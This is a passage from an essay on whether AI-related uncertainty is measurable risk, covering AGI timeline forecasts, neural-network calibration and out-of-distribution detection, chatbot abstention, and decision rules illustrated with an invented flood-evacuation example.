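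The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reached much earlier dates for a different event. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. Halstead gave this a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

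| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | One company could replace its programmers |
| Condition | It happens before 2100 | Nobody deliberately slows development |
| Forecast | 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 | 60 per cent by January 2030 (Halstead) |

The gap between the two dates does not by itself show disagreement, because someone could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2029 and AGI, on the panel's demanding definition, in 2050. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also had to define terms more precisely before it could judge Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", and then put the chance at about 6 per cent.

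A simple version of the AI Futures Project's method shows where its own uncertainty comes from. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals until *u* is large enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speed-up of 20. The number of months left is then

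5 × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

With *u* = 2 this is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But people disagree about the present value of *u*. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, which would push the date back to spring 2030. How much AI helps programmers now seems like a factual question, but the estimates differ enough to move the forecast by two and a half years.

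The full model combines this method with two others, which extrapolate METR's time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three methods. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously biased their estimates towards their existing views, which would also explain the agreement.

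These forecasts have moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. A company would rather keep such a system than the best human research team in the world. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

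The large revision suggests that the August probabilities had little weight in Keynes's sense, because one report could move them so far. It isn't a sign of bad reasoning, since new evidence ought to change people's minds. The report is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Some of the public's uncertainty about AI therefore concerns things that people inside the companies already know. METR itself would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

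### Do the probabilities make it risk?

Forecasters give probabilities for the arrival of AGI. A follower of Savage would say that the uncertainty is therefore not Knightian and that policymakers should simply use these probabilities. Knight would class them with the estimate made by the manufacturer in his example, because AGI will arrive at most once and nobody can count similar cases.

People can check shorter forecasts, though, and judge the forecasters by them. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. That suggests the experts underestimate the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project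 has had the opposite problem. In August, it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, its scenario from the previous year. But by November, it calculated from METR's report that the speed-up of research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These records are useful, but they are short and change quickly, and forecasters who are right about next year's test scores may not be right about 2050.

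A decision analyst can also reply that the forecasters disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

For example, suppose one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within their forecasts is 10², or 100. Their central dates are each 10 years from the average of 2040, so the variance between them is also 100. Pooling the forecasts adds the two variances, which gives a central date of 2040 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 years. The pooled figures don't show that both experts' central estimates are 10 years away from 2040. The engineers split the five networks' uncertainty in a similar way.

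Forecasters also disagree about the same event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed slightly with the November forecast, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and a blog, but they disagree more persistently about when AI will match top human experts at almost everything. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their dates weren't converging as the event came closer, one of the forecasters agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

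METR (2025) ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because experts disagreed about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some thought that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted that the effect would be so dramatic. More measurements may not resolve such differences.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the measurements themselves. He argues that evaluators need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it managing much shorter tasks than METR's charts suggest, and at OpenAI task length grew far more slowly from June to October than those charts predict. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, and METR's November report is about Anthropic. The two sides are therefore partly describing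 different companies, as well as different kinds of task.

A Bayesian can still form a single distribution by weighting each expert or method, as the AI Futures Project does with its three methods. But a minister has no more reason to accept those weights than the first hydrologist had to accept the town's weighted average.

The forecasters also adjust their probabilities for what their models leave out. In August, Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60, partly because of unknown unknowns. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model, moving his median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he still thought the later date looked better. The group's November forecast is that an AI able to replace the best researchers will arrive in 2027. Such an AI could presumably also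 write code, so if the forecast is right, Lifland's allowance for the unknown moved the date in the wrong direction.

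## Do reported uncertainties hold on unfamiliar data?

Researchers can check a neural network's probabilities by giving it data unlike its training data and counting how often its predictions are right. The result bears on the dispute between Knight and Savage. If predictions made with 80 per cent confidence on unfamiliar data are right about 80 per cent of the time, people can treat the network's uncertainty on such data much like ordinary risk. If they are right 50 per cent of the time on one kind of unfamiliar data and 90 per cent on another, the reported 80 per cent is closer to what Knight called an estimate.

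A poorly calibrated network can still be safe to use if it detects unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a person. Researchers usually test the detection step, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, separately from calibration.

### Blurred photographs and new bacteria

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the main methods of the time for estimating uncertainty on photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertisements. They trained networks on ordinary data, then tested them on data that was less and less like it. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so they could still count the networks' mistakes.

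They measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |acc(*B*) − conf(*B*)|

Here |*B*| is the number of predictions in group *B*, *N* is the total number of predictions, acc(*B*) is the share of the group's predictions that are right, and conf(*B*) is their average confidence. Suppose a network makes half its predictions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 per cent of them right. It makes the other half with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent of them right. Its error is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, or 5 percentage points.

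The table gives this error, in percentage points, for two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). A quarter of the distorted test sets had an error at least as large as the figure under "upper quartile".

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
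| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

In temperature scaling, engineers divide all of a trained network's scores by one number, chosen so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on familiar data. For example, scores of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" give a dog probability of 98 per cent, but dividing both by 2 lowers it to 88 per cent. Since the divisor is the same for every picture, the method can't make a larger correction for unfamiliar ones. It worked well on undistorted photographs and much less well on badly distorted ones. On the advertising data, where the researchers randomly replaced some of the category codes, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

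Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to unfamiliar data. Ensembles did best on most measures. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, so the invented town's ensemble is a sensible size.

The ensemble's results are more encouraging for the town than the overall finding. If its 4 per cent forecast were too low by the median error on CIFAR-10, the true chance of a flood would be about 8 per cent and the mayor could still stay. With the upper-quartile error, it would be 15 per cent and she should leave. This comparison is rough because the errors are averages over forecasts of every size, but it does show that she would need to know which distortion an eastern storm resembles, which nobody knows.

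In a harder test, from genetics, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria and then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. When the best method was at least 90 per cent confident in a prediction, it was right less than 65 per cent of the time. The exact figure depends on how many new bacteria were in the mixture, because the networks could only name the ten classes they were trained on and so were wrong about every new one. But networks with reliable uncertainties would have given those wrong predictions low confidence, and these networks often failed to do so.

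A forecast also needs more than low calibration error to be useful. If the river floods on 4 per cent of stormy nights, a program that gives 4 per cent every stormy night is perfectly calibrated but never helps the mayor decide. It would stay calibrated in eastern storms only if they happened to flood the town equally often.

### Confidence far from the data

The networks in those experiments made mistakes on inputs fairly near their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer on inputs further away.

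The proof concerns networks built from a simple calculation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the score for each class changes at a constant rate as the input changes. Someone who starts from an input and keeps multiplying it by larger numbers will eventually enter a region and never leave it. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The network turns its scores *f* into probabilities by

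P(class *k*) = e^(*f*ₖ) / Σ e^(*f*ᵣ), with the sum running over all classes *r*,

so a growing gap pushes the probability of one class towards 1.

Suppose the windy storms in the town's record passed quickly and flooded the town a little less often. In the outermost region, the score for "flood" minus the score for "no flood" might be 1 − 0.05 × the wind speed in kilometres per hour.

| Wind speed (km/h) | Score gap | Probability of a flood |
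|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 60 | −2 | 12 per cent |
| 100 | −4 | 1.8 per cent |
| 200 | −9 | 0.01 per cent |

The network reports its lowest uncertainty for a storm with winds of 200 kilometres per hour, although the record contains no such storm. All five of the town's networks could make this mistake for the same storm.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel brightness can't, so Hein and colleagues also tested real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its average confidence on other pictures. They then trained another version to give low confidence on random noise, including noise they had altered to make the network as confident as possible.

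| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 94.9 per cent | 94.8 per cent |
| House numbers | 80.0 per cent | 26.3 per cent |
| Random noise | 82.5 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| Classrooms | 73.8 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4 per cent | 76.4 per cent |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10 per cent. The ordinary network's confidence fell on unfamiliar pictures, but too little to be of much use. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar pictures would also have accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. Training with noise largely solved this problem for house numbers but did nothing for classrooms or other objects. This training seems to work for inputs that resemble the noise in some way, and an engineer can't know beforehand whether the next unfamiliar input will resemble it.

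Rudner and Toner describe the same weakness in medicine. A program trained to be uncertain about common image faults may still fail at a second hospital that uses different equipment. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, attributes overconfidence to the usual goal of training, which is to reduce errors on familiar data, with no penalty for confidence on other data. His remedies include training on artificial outliers, some of them made by an image generator, and on unlabelled data collected after deployment. Unlabelled data might help the town, since a neighbouring valley may have rainfall readings from eastern storms even if nobody there recorded how the river responded. The readings would help the networks recognise such a storm but not learn whether it floods the town.

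High confidence far from the training data is avoidable. Hein and colleagues show that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives every class about the same probability there. Its scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, so they are all nearly zero when the input is far from those examples. If such a network had to choose between "flood" and "no flood" for a storm very unlike those in its training data, it would put the chance of a flood at about 50 per cent.

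A forecast of 50 per cent is a better warning than 0.01 per cent, but it isn't calibrated either. If eastern storms flood the town one time in twenty, the forecast is 45 points too high, and the mayor will evacuate every time. A network can be suitably unsure even when the probability it reports doesn't match any frequency. Supporters of credal sets make roughly this complaint about single probabilities.

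### What a detector has to assume

In practice, engineers often want only a warning that an input is unfamiliar. In the usual theory of OOD detection, a program trains on familiar examples alone. It then meets a mixture in which a share α of the inputs come from some unfamiliar distribution. Its error rate is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs it rejects) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts).

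In one example, a tenth of the inputs are unfamiliar, and the program wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the familiar inputs and wrongly accepts 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Its error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 8.5 per cent. The problem is learnable if some program can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate, given enough familiar examples.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no program can detect unfamiliar inputs in general. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the town measures only rainfall, and both western and eastern storms can bring 40 millimetres. The best way to classify a reading of 40 depends on how often eastern storms produce it, but the training data contain no eastern storms.

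*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be impossible even when no input could belong to both the familiar and unfamiliar groups, however many examples the program gets. For example, you can't tell from a finite record of storms of 20, 25 and 30 millimetres whether a storm of 27 is an ordinary one that hadn't come up yet or the first of a new kind.

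The program needs a further assumption, and some fairly natural ones are enough. Suppose the engineers know that unfamiliar storms always differ from every possible familiar storm by more than 3 millimetres. A 27-millimetre storm must then be familiar, because it is within 3 millimetres of the recorded 25-millimetre storm. The program can accept any storm within 3 millimetres of a past one and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar storm, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the record grows.

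Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish problems that a program can eventually solve from those where someone can also state in advance how many examples will be enough.

| What the engineers may assume | Solvable eventually? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not in general | No |
| They are separated by at least a known distance | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a known range |
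| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a known range |
| They never overlap, anything between two familiar inputs is familiar, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

These results are more hopeful than those of Fang and colleagues, though the two papers mostly agree. Fang and colleagues also find favourable cases, such as unfamiliar pictures whose subjects and styles clearly differ from those of the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar examples.

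In both papers, the program starts with a collection of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and isn't told which pair it will face. The guarantee covers only pairs in the collection, so somebody has to describe in advance what a surprise might look like. Open-world critics object to this requirement. Garov and Chaudhuri prove, under a technical condition, that if the collection is varied enough, no number of examples fixed in advance suffices.

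A simple rule will flag tonight's storm as unlike any in the town's records if the engineers record wind direction, but the storm may look ordinary if they record only rainfall. A detector can detect only differences that show up in the variables people chose to measure. Even a warning that the storm is from the east doesn't give the mayor a probability.

### The wrong question

Most practical detectors reuse a network trained for another purpose instead of starting from such assumptions. They treat low confidence or unusual features as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. For example, a network trained to read zip codes learns which digit an image most resembles, but not whether the image shows a digit at all.

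A classifier's confidence does not always match how familiar an input is. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 gets low confidence, so the detector rejects it even though it is ordinary handwriting. A capital B may get high confidence as an 8 and have features close to those of other 8s, so the detector accepts it. Training on more digits would make the classifier better at telling digits apart but would not teach it about letters. Li and colleagues conclude that some of these errors are irreducible. They find that larger models, more data, estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on outliers all fail to correct this mismatch.

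One alternative is to model the inputs themselves and reject those to which the model assigns low probability. Li and colleagues think this has fundamental limitations of its own. Hein and colleagues had already avoided it because other researchers found that such models can assign high probability to pictures unlike anything in their training data.

For familiar data and mild distortions, it seems enough to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, without knowing whether the input is OOD. A blurred dog that the network still recognises does no harm, while misreading an ordinary handwritten 4 can send a letter to the wrong town. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of such errors. For less familiar inputs, using it this way depends on confidence staying calibrated as the data change, and Ovadia and colleagues found that it does not do so reliably.

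Rudner, who coauthored the paper with Li, had written with Toner a year earlier that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates succeed in most settings. The two views are compatible, because a method can improve the estimates on average and still be unable to tell a B from an 8. Rudner and Toner also warn that a highly confident model may have encountered an unknown unknown.

They also consider conformal prediction, which can guarantee, for example, that 95 out of 100 predicted temperature ranges will contain the correct temperature. Like the similar guarantee for credal sets, this one can fail if new data come from a different process. They say that the data would come from a different process in every application they discuss where models tend to fail, and that often nobody can detect the difference.

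### Questions without an answer

Unlike a zip-code reader, a chatbot can write "I don't know" or point out that a question makes no sense, so its developers don't have to add a class for "none of the above". But they still have to get it to use such replies at the right times, and its uncertainty is harder to measure than a classifier's.

One reason is that a right answer can take many forms, as Rudner and Toner illustrate with the capital of France. Suppose a chatbot would reply "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The entropy across the four replies is 1.85 bits, but grouping them by meaning gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. A researcher who skips the grouping will mistake variation in wording for uncertainty about the answer.

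The probabilities also measure how likely the chatbot is to write a statement, not how likely the statement is to be true. Rudner and Toner mention a conversation soon after ChatGPT's release in which it named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish and then went back to the falcon. The switching was a sign that its answers were unreliable, and someone could have measured it by asking the question several times. But that test would not have caught the error if the chatbot had answered "peregrine falcon" every time, because it would have looked certain.

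Questions with no right answer disrupt calibration in the same way as the new bacteria. Suppose a test has 80 questions that can be answered and 20 that can't, such as one about the second wife of a man who married once. A chatbot answers all 100 with 80 per cent confidence and gets 64 of the 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the answerable questions, but it is right on only 64 per cent of the whole test, so it is overconfident by 16 points overall. A researcher who tested it only on answerable questions would miss this overconfidence.

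If the chatbot instead declined to answer 15 of the 20 impossible questions and 10 of the others, the developers would have to decide whether preventing false answers justified losing the 10 other answers. A chatbot that declined every question would give no false answers, so a test of abstention has to count both false answers and needless refusals, as the error rate for OOD detection counts both kinds of mistake.

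Du's dissertation applies ideas from out-of-distribution detection to language models. Its method takes unlabelled answers a model has produced in use, estimates from the model's internal calculations which are likely to be false, and trains a classifier on those estimates. The classifier may catch many false answers, but it doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar questions, because models also give false answers about familiar subjects and can answer some unfamiliar questions correctly.

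### Does scale remove the problem?

To test whether larger networks would do better, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong distortion. This is weak evidence about current models, because the change was small and the networks were tiny by today's standards. Li and colleagues' objection holds up better as networks improve, because it concerns the task a network learns rather than its performance on that task.

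Scale can also help by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. Suppose a model fails on half of unfamiliar inputs and on none of the others. If broader training cuts the unfamiliar share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, its overall failure rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Users will rightly find it far more reliable. But it still fails on half of the unfamiliar inputs that remain, and users who have come to trust it may be less likely to check its answers.

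Using an American-trained driving program in Britain, an example from Lehman and colleagues, would test this remaining part. In January 2025 they called doing so without further training "exceedingly ambitious", although people drive abroad on holiday. The program would have to drive on the left, and the layout of an unfamiliar junction would be the reverse of what it had learned.

The result would depend heavily on how much British driving data the program had learned from. A company that first collects a thousand hours of data in London is running a useful but different test, of how quickly its program learns. The test would also be easier if the program had learned from data from Japan, where people also drive on the left, or used a language model trained on the British Highway Code. The human driver has some prior knowledge too. She has probably seen British streets in films, and she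 knows before she leaves the airport that the traffic will be on the other side.

The program could also drive well in Britain even if its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. To check them, the developers could have it predict how often a human would need to take over, then count the takeovers. If it predicts one per 1,000 kilometres and there are five per 1,000, it may still be a good driver, but its estimate was too low.

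### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test set in new game-like environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments, but the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

Low scores at launch don't show what later models can do. Suppose one of them solves most of the games.

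A model that worked out the rules of most of the games it met would be strong evidence against the idea that trained models can only repeat what they have practised. It would have at least some of the ability that Samothrakis and colleagues wanted to test, and its success would show that the launch scores did not prove a basic limit.

A higher score on the games would be weaker evidence about surprises in general. The games are new, but they share an existing format, and developers can train models on similar ones. The score alone wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning about new things and how much from familiarity with the format. The designers also ensured that people can solve every game. A mayor facing a strange storm may have no such solution, and can't try a few moves to see what happens.

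The score also measures success, not calibration. Suppose a model forecasts a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 100 new games and solves 63. It has done well at the games but is overconfident by 27 percentage points. If another model forecasts a 20 per cent chance for each game and solves 20, its forecasts are a better guide to whether anyone should rely on it. Evaluators could collect such forecasts before each game with little extra work.

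### A test that would separate the views

The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either side. The ensembles that Ovadia and colleagues tested stayed fairly well calibrated under most distortions, but not all. The distortions were artificial changes to familiar pictures, which are a poor substitute for real novelty, such as a new kind of storm. A better test would use many kinds of novelty and check the probabilities themselves.

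Suppose researchers collect records from 400 rivers. For each river, they remove all storms of one kind from the training data, such as storms from the east, storms that fall on snow, or storms that follow a drought. The kind can differ from river to river, and someone other than the networks' developers chooses it. The researchers then train an ensemble of networks for each river and test it on one of the missing storms.

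In the simple case where every ensemble gives a 4 per cent chance of a flood, about 16 of the 400 storms will cause floods if the forecasts are calibrated, and rarely more than 24. If the true rate is 10 per cent, about 40 will, and rarely fewer than 28. The researchers could tell these results apart, but not if all 400 were eastern storms on a single river, because one mistake about where the water goes would spoil every forecast.

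If the forecasts came true at about the stated rate for each kind of missing storm, the mayor would have good reason to treat her 4 per cent as close to risk. Knight could accept this, since he allowed people to group judgments by who made them, and the ensembles would now have a track record on unfamiliar storms. A consistent error would be nearly as good. If the true rate were always about twice the forecast, the town could double its figure to 8 per cent and the mayor would stay.

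The Knightian reading would be stronger if the errors varied unpredictably from one kind of storm to another. A forecast of 4 per cent might correspond to an actual frequency of 1 per cent after a drought and 40 per cent on snow. The average over all 400 rivers might still be right, but it wouldn't help a town facing one particular kind of storm.

If the networks failed this test, a follower of Savage could still keep the theory, which requires only that a person's preferences be consistent. But he would have to stop using the networks' figure as his own probability and put a wider margin around it, with little basis for deciding how wide. Even a perfect result would cover only kinds of storm that the researchers know about, since those are the only kinds they can remove. It would also give the mayor no information about the hillside, because the ensembles forecast only whether the river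 will flood.

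## What each meaning tells a decision-maker to do

The mayor has to choose by nine o'clock, whether or not anyone has tested her networks on unfamiliar storms. She can evacuate everyone, no one, or only the people who would find it hardest to escape a flood, such as hospital patients. The table gives invented losses for each choice. The loss from a full evacuation is larger here, relative to the loss from a flood, than in the earlier examples, so her 10 per cent threshold no longer applies.

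| Action | Loss if there is no flood | Loss if there is a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 |
| Move the vulnerable | 10 | 60 |
| Evacuate everyone | 40 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability of a flood, the expected loss is 100*p* for staying, 10 + 50*p* for moving the vulnerable and 40 for evacuating everyone. Staying is best when *p* is below 20 per cent, moving the vulnerable between 20 and 60 per cent, and evacuating everyone above 60 per cent. All five networks estimate tonight's probability at 6 per cent or less, so a mayor who trusts them will not move anyone.

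### When the networks disagree

Suppose the networks had instead given the probabilities in the credal-set example, which run from 10 to 90 per cent and average 50.

| Action | Expected loss at 50 per cent | Highest expected loss over the interval | Largest regret over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Move the vulnerable | 35 | 55 | 15 |
| Evacuate everyone | 40 | 40 | 30 |

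A mayor who uses the average moves only vulnerable residents. Under the maximin rule, which compares actions by their highest expected loss, she evacuates everyone. Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, she picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall against the best action. She then moves only vulnerable residents, as she did using the average.

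At 10 per cent, staying is best, with an expected loss of 10, so evacuating, with an expected loss of 40, has a regret of 30. At 90 per cent, evacuating is best, and moving the vulnerable, with an expected loss of 55, has a regret of 15. She only has to check the two ends of the interval, because an action's regret always reaches its maximum at one of them.

Critics of worst-case rules call them overcautious. If the true chance of a flood were 10 per cent, then over 20 such nights evacuating every time would cost 800, while moving the vulnerable would cost 300 and staying would cost 200. A defender can reply that the mayor doesn't know the chance is 10 per cent. If it were 90 per cent, evacuating would still cost 800, but moving the vulnerable would cost 1,100 and staying would cost 1,800. Paying a certain 800 seems reasonable if losing 1,800 would ruin the town, but otherwise it seems wasteful.

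Minimax regret is often less cautious, but its recommendation can depend on options the mayor doesn't choose. Suppose the army offers to evacuate everyone and sandbag the houses, with a loss of 65 if there is no flood and 15 if there is one. At a 90 per cent chance of a flood, the army's plan has an expected loss of 20, so the regret of moving the vulnerable rises to 35. Evacuating everyone without the army now has the smallest maximum regret, at 30, compared with 50 for the army's plan. The mayor therefore turns down the army's offer but, because it was available, switches from moving the vulnerable to evacuating everyone. Many decision theorists find this hard to defend.

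Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree about whether to act at all. Across the hydrologists' range of 1 to 30 per cent, the highest expected loss is 30 for staying and 25 for moving the vulnerable, so maximin favours moving them. The largest regret is 5 for staying and 9.5 for moving the vulnerable, so minimax regret favours staying.

None of this helps if the networks agree on a wrong probability. If all five gave 2 per cent, the interval would shrink to a single point and the mayor would not evacuate under any of the three rules. If the true chance were 90 per cent, her expected loss would be 90, compared with 40 if she evacuated.

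### A flood that cuts the road

The table of losses leaves out a flood that cuts the road out of town while people are on it. If someone thinks of this in time, the mayor can add a column for it, with losses of, say, 100 for staying, 70 for moving the vulnerable and 150 for evacuating everyone.

Suppose she still puts the chance of a flood between 10 and 90 per cent but has no idea what share of floods would cut the road. The highest expected losses are now 90, 64 and 139, so under the maximin rule she moves the vulnerable. Evacuating everyone, previously the most cautious choice, is now the worst under that rule. Her choice under minimax regret stays the same.

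A worst-case rule therefore protects her only against the worst case on her list. Open-world critics would tell her to spend some of the evening looking for missing events, and perhaps to favour actions she can reverse. This advice is hard to put into a formula, but it can be very useful. Even at a 90 per cent chance of a flood, evacuating everyone is no better than moving the vulnerable if at least one flood in six would cut the road. She might learn more about that risk by calling whoever maintains the road than from another network.

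### How wrong can the forecast be?

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty, starts from a best estimate and asks how far it could be wrong before a plan fails. The mayor first sets the largest expected loss she will accept, *L*. The robustness of an action *a* is then

the largest *h* such that loss(*a*, *p*) ≤ *L* for every *p* within *h* of the estimate.

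She chooses the action with the greatest robustness. With the networks' average of 4 per cent as the estimate, the results are as follows.

| Largest acceptable loss | Stay | Move the vulnerable | Evacuate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate |
| 30 | 26 points | 36 points | Fails at the estimate |
| 50 | 46 points | 76 points | Never fails |

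The mayor evacuates no one if the largest loss she can accept is 10, moves the vulnerable if it is 30, and evacuates everyone if it is 50. A lower limit leads to less evacuation because evacuating everyone always brings a loss of 40, which is more than she can accept in the first two cases.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method measures distance from an estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. He also argues that the method is a form of maximin under another name. The method's defenders answer that the estimate is the best one available, and that people often know what loss they can bear better than they know a probability. A margin of 36 points is useful to the mayor, but it doesn't show whether an eastern storm is likely to exceed it.

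### When a program should hand over

Machine-learning researchers can also act on uncertainty by letting the program decline to answer. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys the methods. The simplest uses a confidence threshold, like the one for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the program's answers, but it also reduces coverage, the share of cases the program answers.

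Engineers can also derive the threshold from the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for handing the case to a person, the program should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.1, so the threshold is 90 per cent confidence. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970, assuming that the program knows the true probabilities.

Weytjens (2025), in *Uncertainty*, trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to classify irises into three species, using measurements of 30 flowers, and tested it on another 120. To reach 97 per cent accuracy, the model had to decline to classify the most uncertain 14 per cent of cases, or about 17 flowers. He chose this threshold using the same 120 flowers, so accuracy on new ones might be a little lower. All the flowers belonged to the three species in the training data, so the test doesn't show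 how the model would handle a fourth.

In the flood case, suppose that consulting a hydrologist adds 5 units of loss through delay and that she always knows whether the river will flood. At a 50 per cent chance of flooding, the mayor's best expected loss is 35 without her and 20 with her, because the mayor then evacuates only on nights when the river will flood. The call is clearly worth making. At 4 per cent, her knowledge lowers the expected loss only from 4 to 1.6, which doesn't justify the delay. By the same calculation, the program should hand over whenever it puts the chance of a flood between about 8 and 88 per cent.

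The program would not hand over the decision at tonight's forecast of 4 per cent, even though no eastern storm is on record. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat abstaining on ambiguous cases separately from abstaining on novel ones. They mention a medical program that makes no predictions for patients younger than any in its training data. The town could similarly refer every eastern storm to a hydrologist, whatever the networks predict.

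Handing over the decision assumes that the person does better than the program. If the hydrologist were right only 70 per cent of the time, whether or not a flood was coming, her advice at a 50 per cent chance of flooding would reduce the expected loss from 35 to 32.5. This reduction of 2.5 is less than the cost of the call. The town also has two hydrologists who disagree, so it would have to decide which one to call.

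Researchers have partly addressed this with "learning to defer", in which a program learns from a person's record which cases to hand to them. The hydrologist only has to outperform the program by enough to justify asking her. But the method needs examples of her judgments, and she has no more of a record on eastern storms than the networks do.

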